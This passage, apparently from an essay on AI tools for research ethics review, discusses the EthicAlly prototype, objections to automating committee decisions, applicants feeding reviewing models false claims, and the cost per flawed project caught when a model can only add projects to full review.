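The evidence for such tools is still limited. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite an early study that gave seven cases to four language models. Each model found several ethical issues, but its researchers also reported important omissions. Current models are much more capable, so those omissions are a poor guide to what a new model would miss. But seven cases are far too few to measure a miss rate, and a committee needs that rate before it lets a model clear projects alone.

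*EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) takes a more cautious approach and helps researchers before they apply. A social scientist pastes a proposal into a web page, and within a minute Claude Sonnet 4 returns likely concerns, suggested changes and a risk score from 1 to 5. The tool is only a prototype, but AI may save the most time at this stage, since researchers in the hospital improvement study spent three times as long preparing their applications as committees spent approving them.

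Grohmann objects to automating committee decisions. A model can give different answers to the same proposal, and one trained on a biased committee's decisions may copy the bias. If a model's mistake hurts someone, it may be unclear who is responsible. Both papers raise the concern that members will think less carefully once a machine has done a first analysis. Inconsistency is the weakest of these objections, because human committees are inconsistent too, and a committee can run a model several times and look at the cases where its answers differ.

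A model reviewing an AI project reads only what the applicant has written, which may be false. The Reddit researchers, for example, told their own model that users had consented when nobody had. Applicants could also use the reviewing model to rewrite a plan until it passed, without changing the research. A company that reviews its projects with its own model has not added an independent reviewer.

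For now, it is safest to let AI add projects to the list for full review but never remove them. In the invented example, a model could reread the 850 projects that the screen let through. If it flagged 100 of them, including two of the four flawed ones, the committee would spend another 1,000 hours and catch about two more flawed projects. That is roughly 560 hours for each extra catch, a quarter of the hours per catch if the committee reviewed everything. If the model flagged 500 projects to find the same two, each extra catch would take more hours than it would if the committee reviewed everything, so a committee should test how many false alarms a model raises before adopting it.
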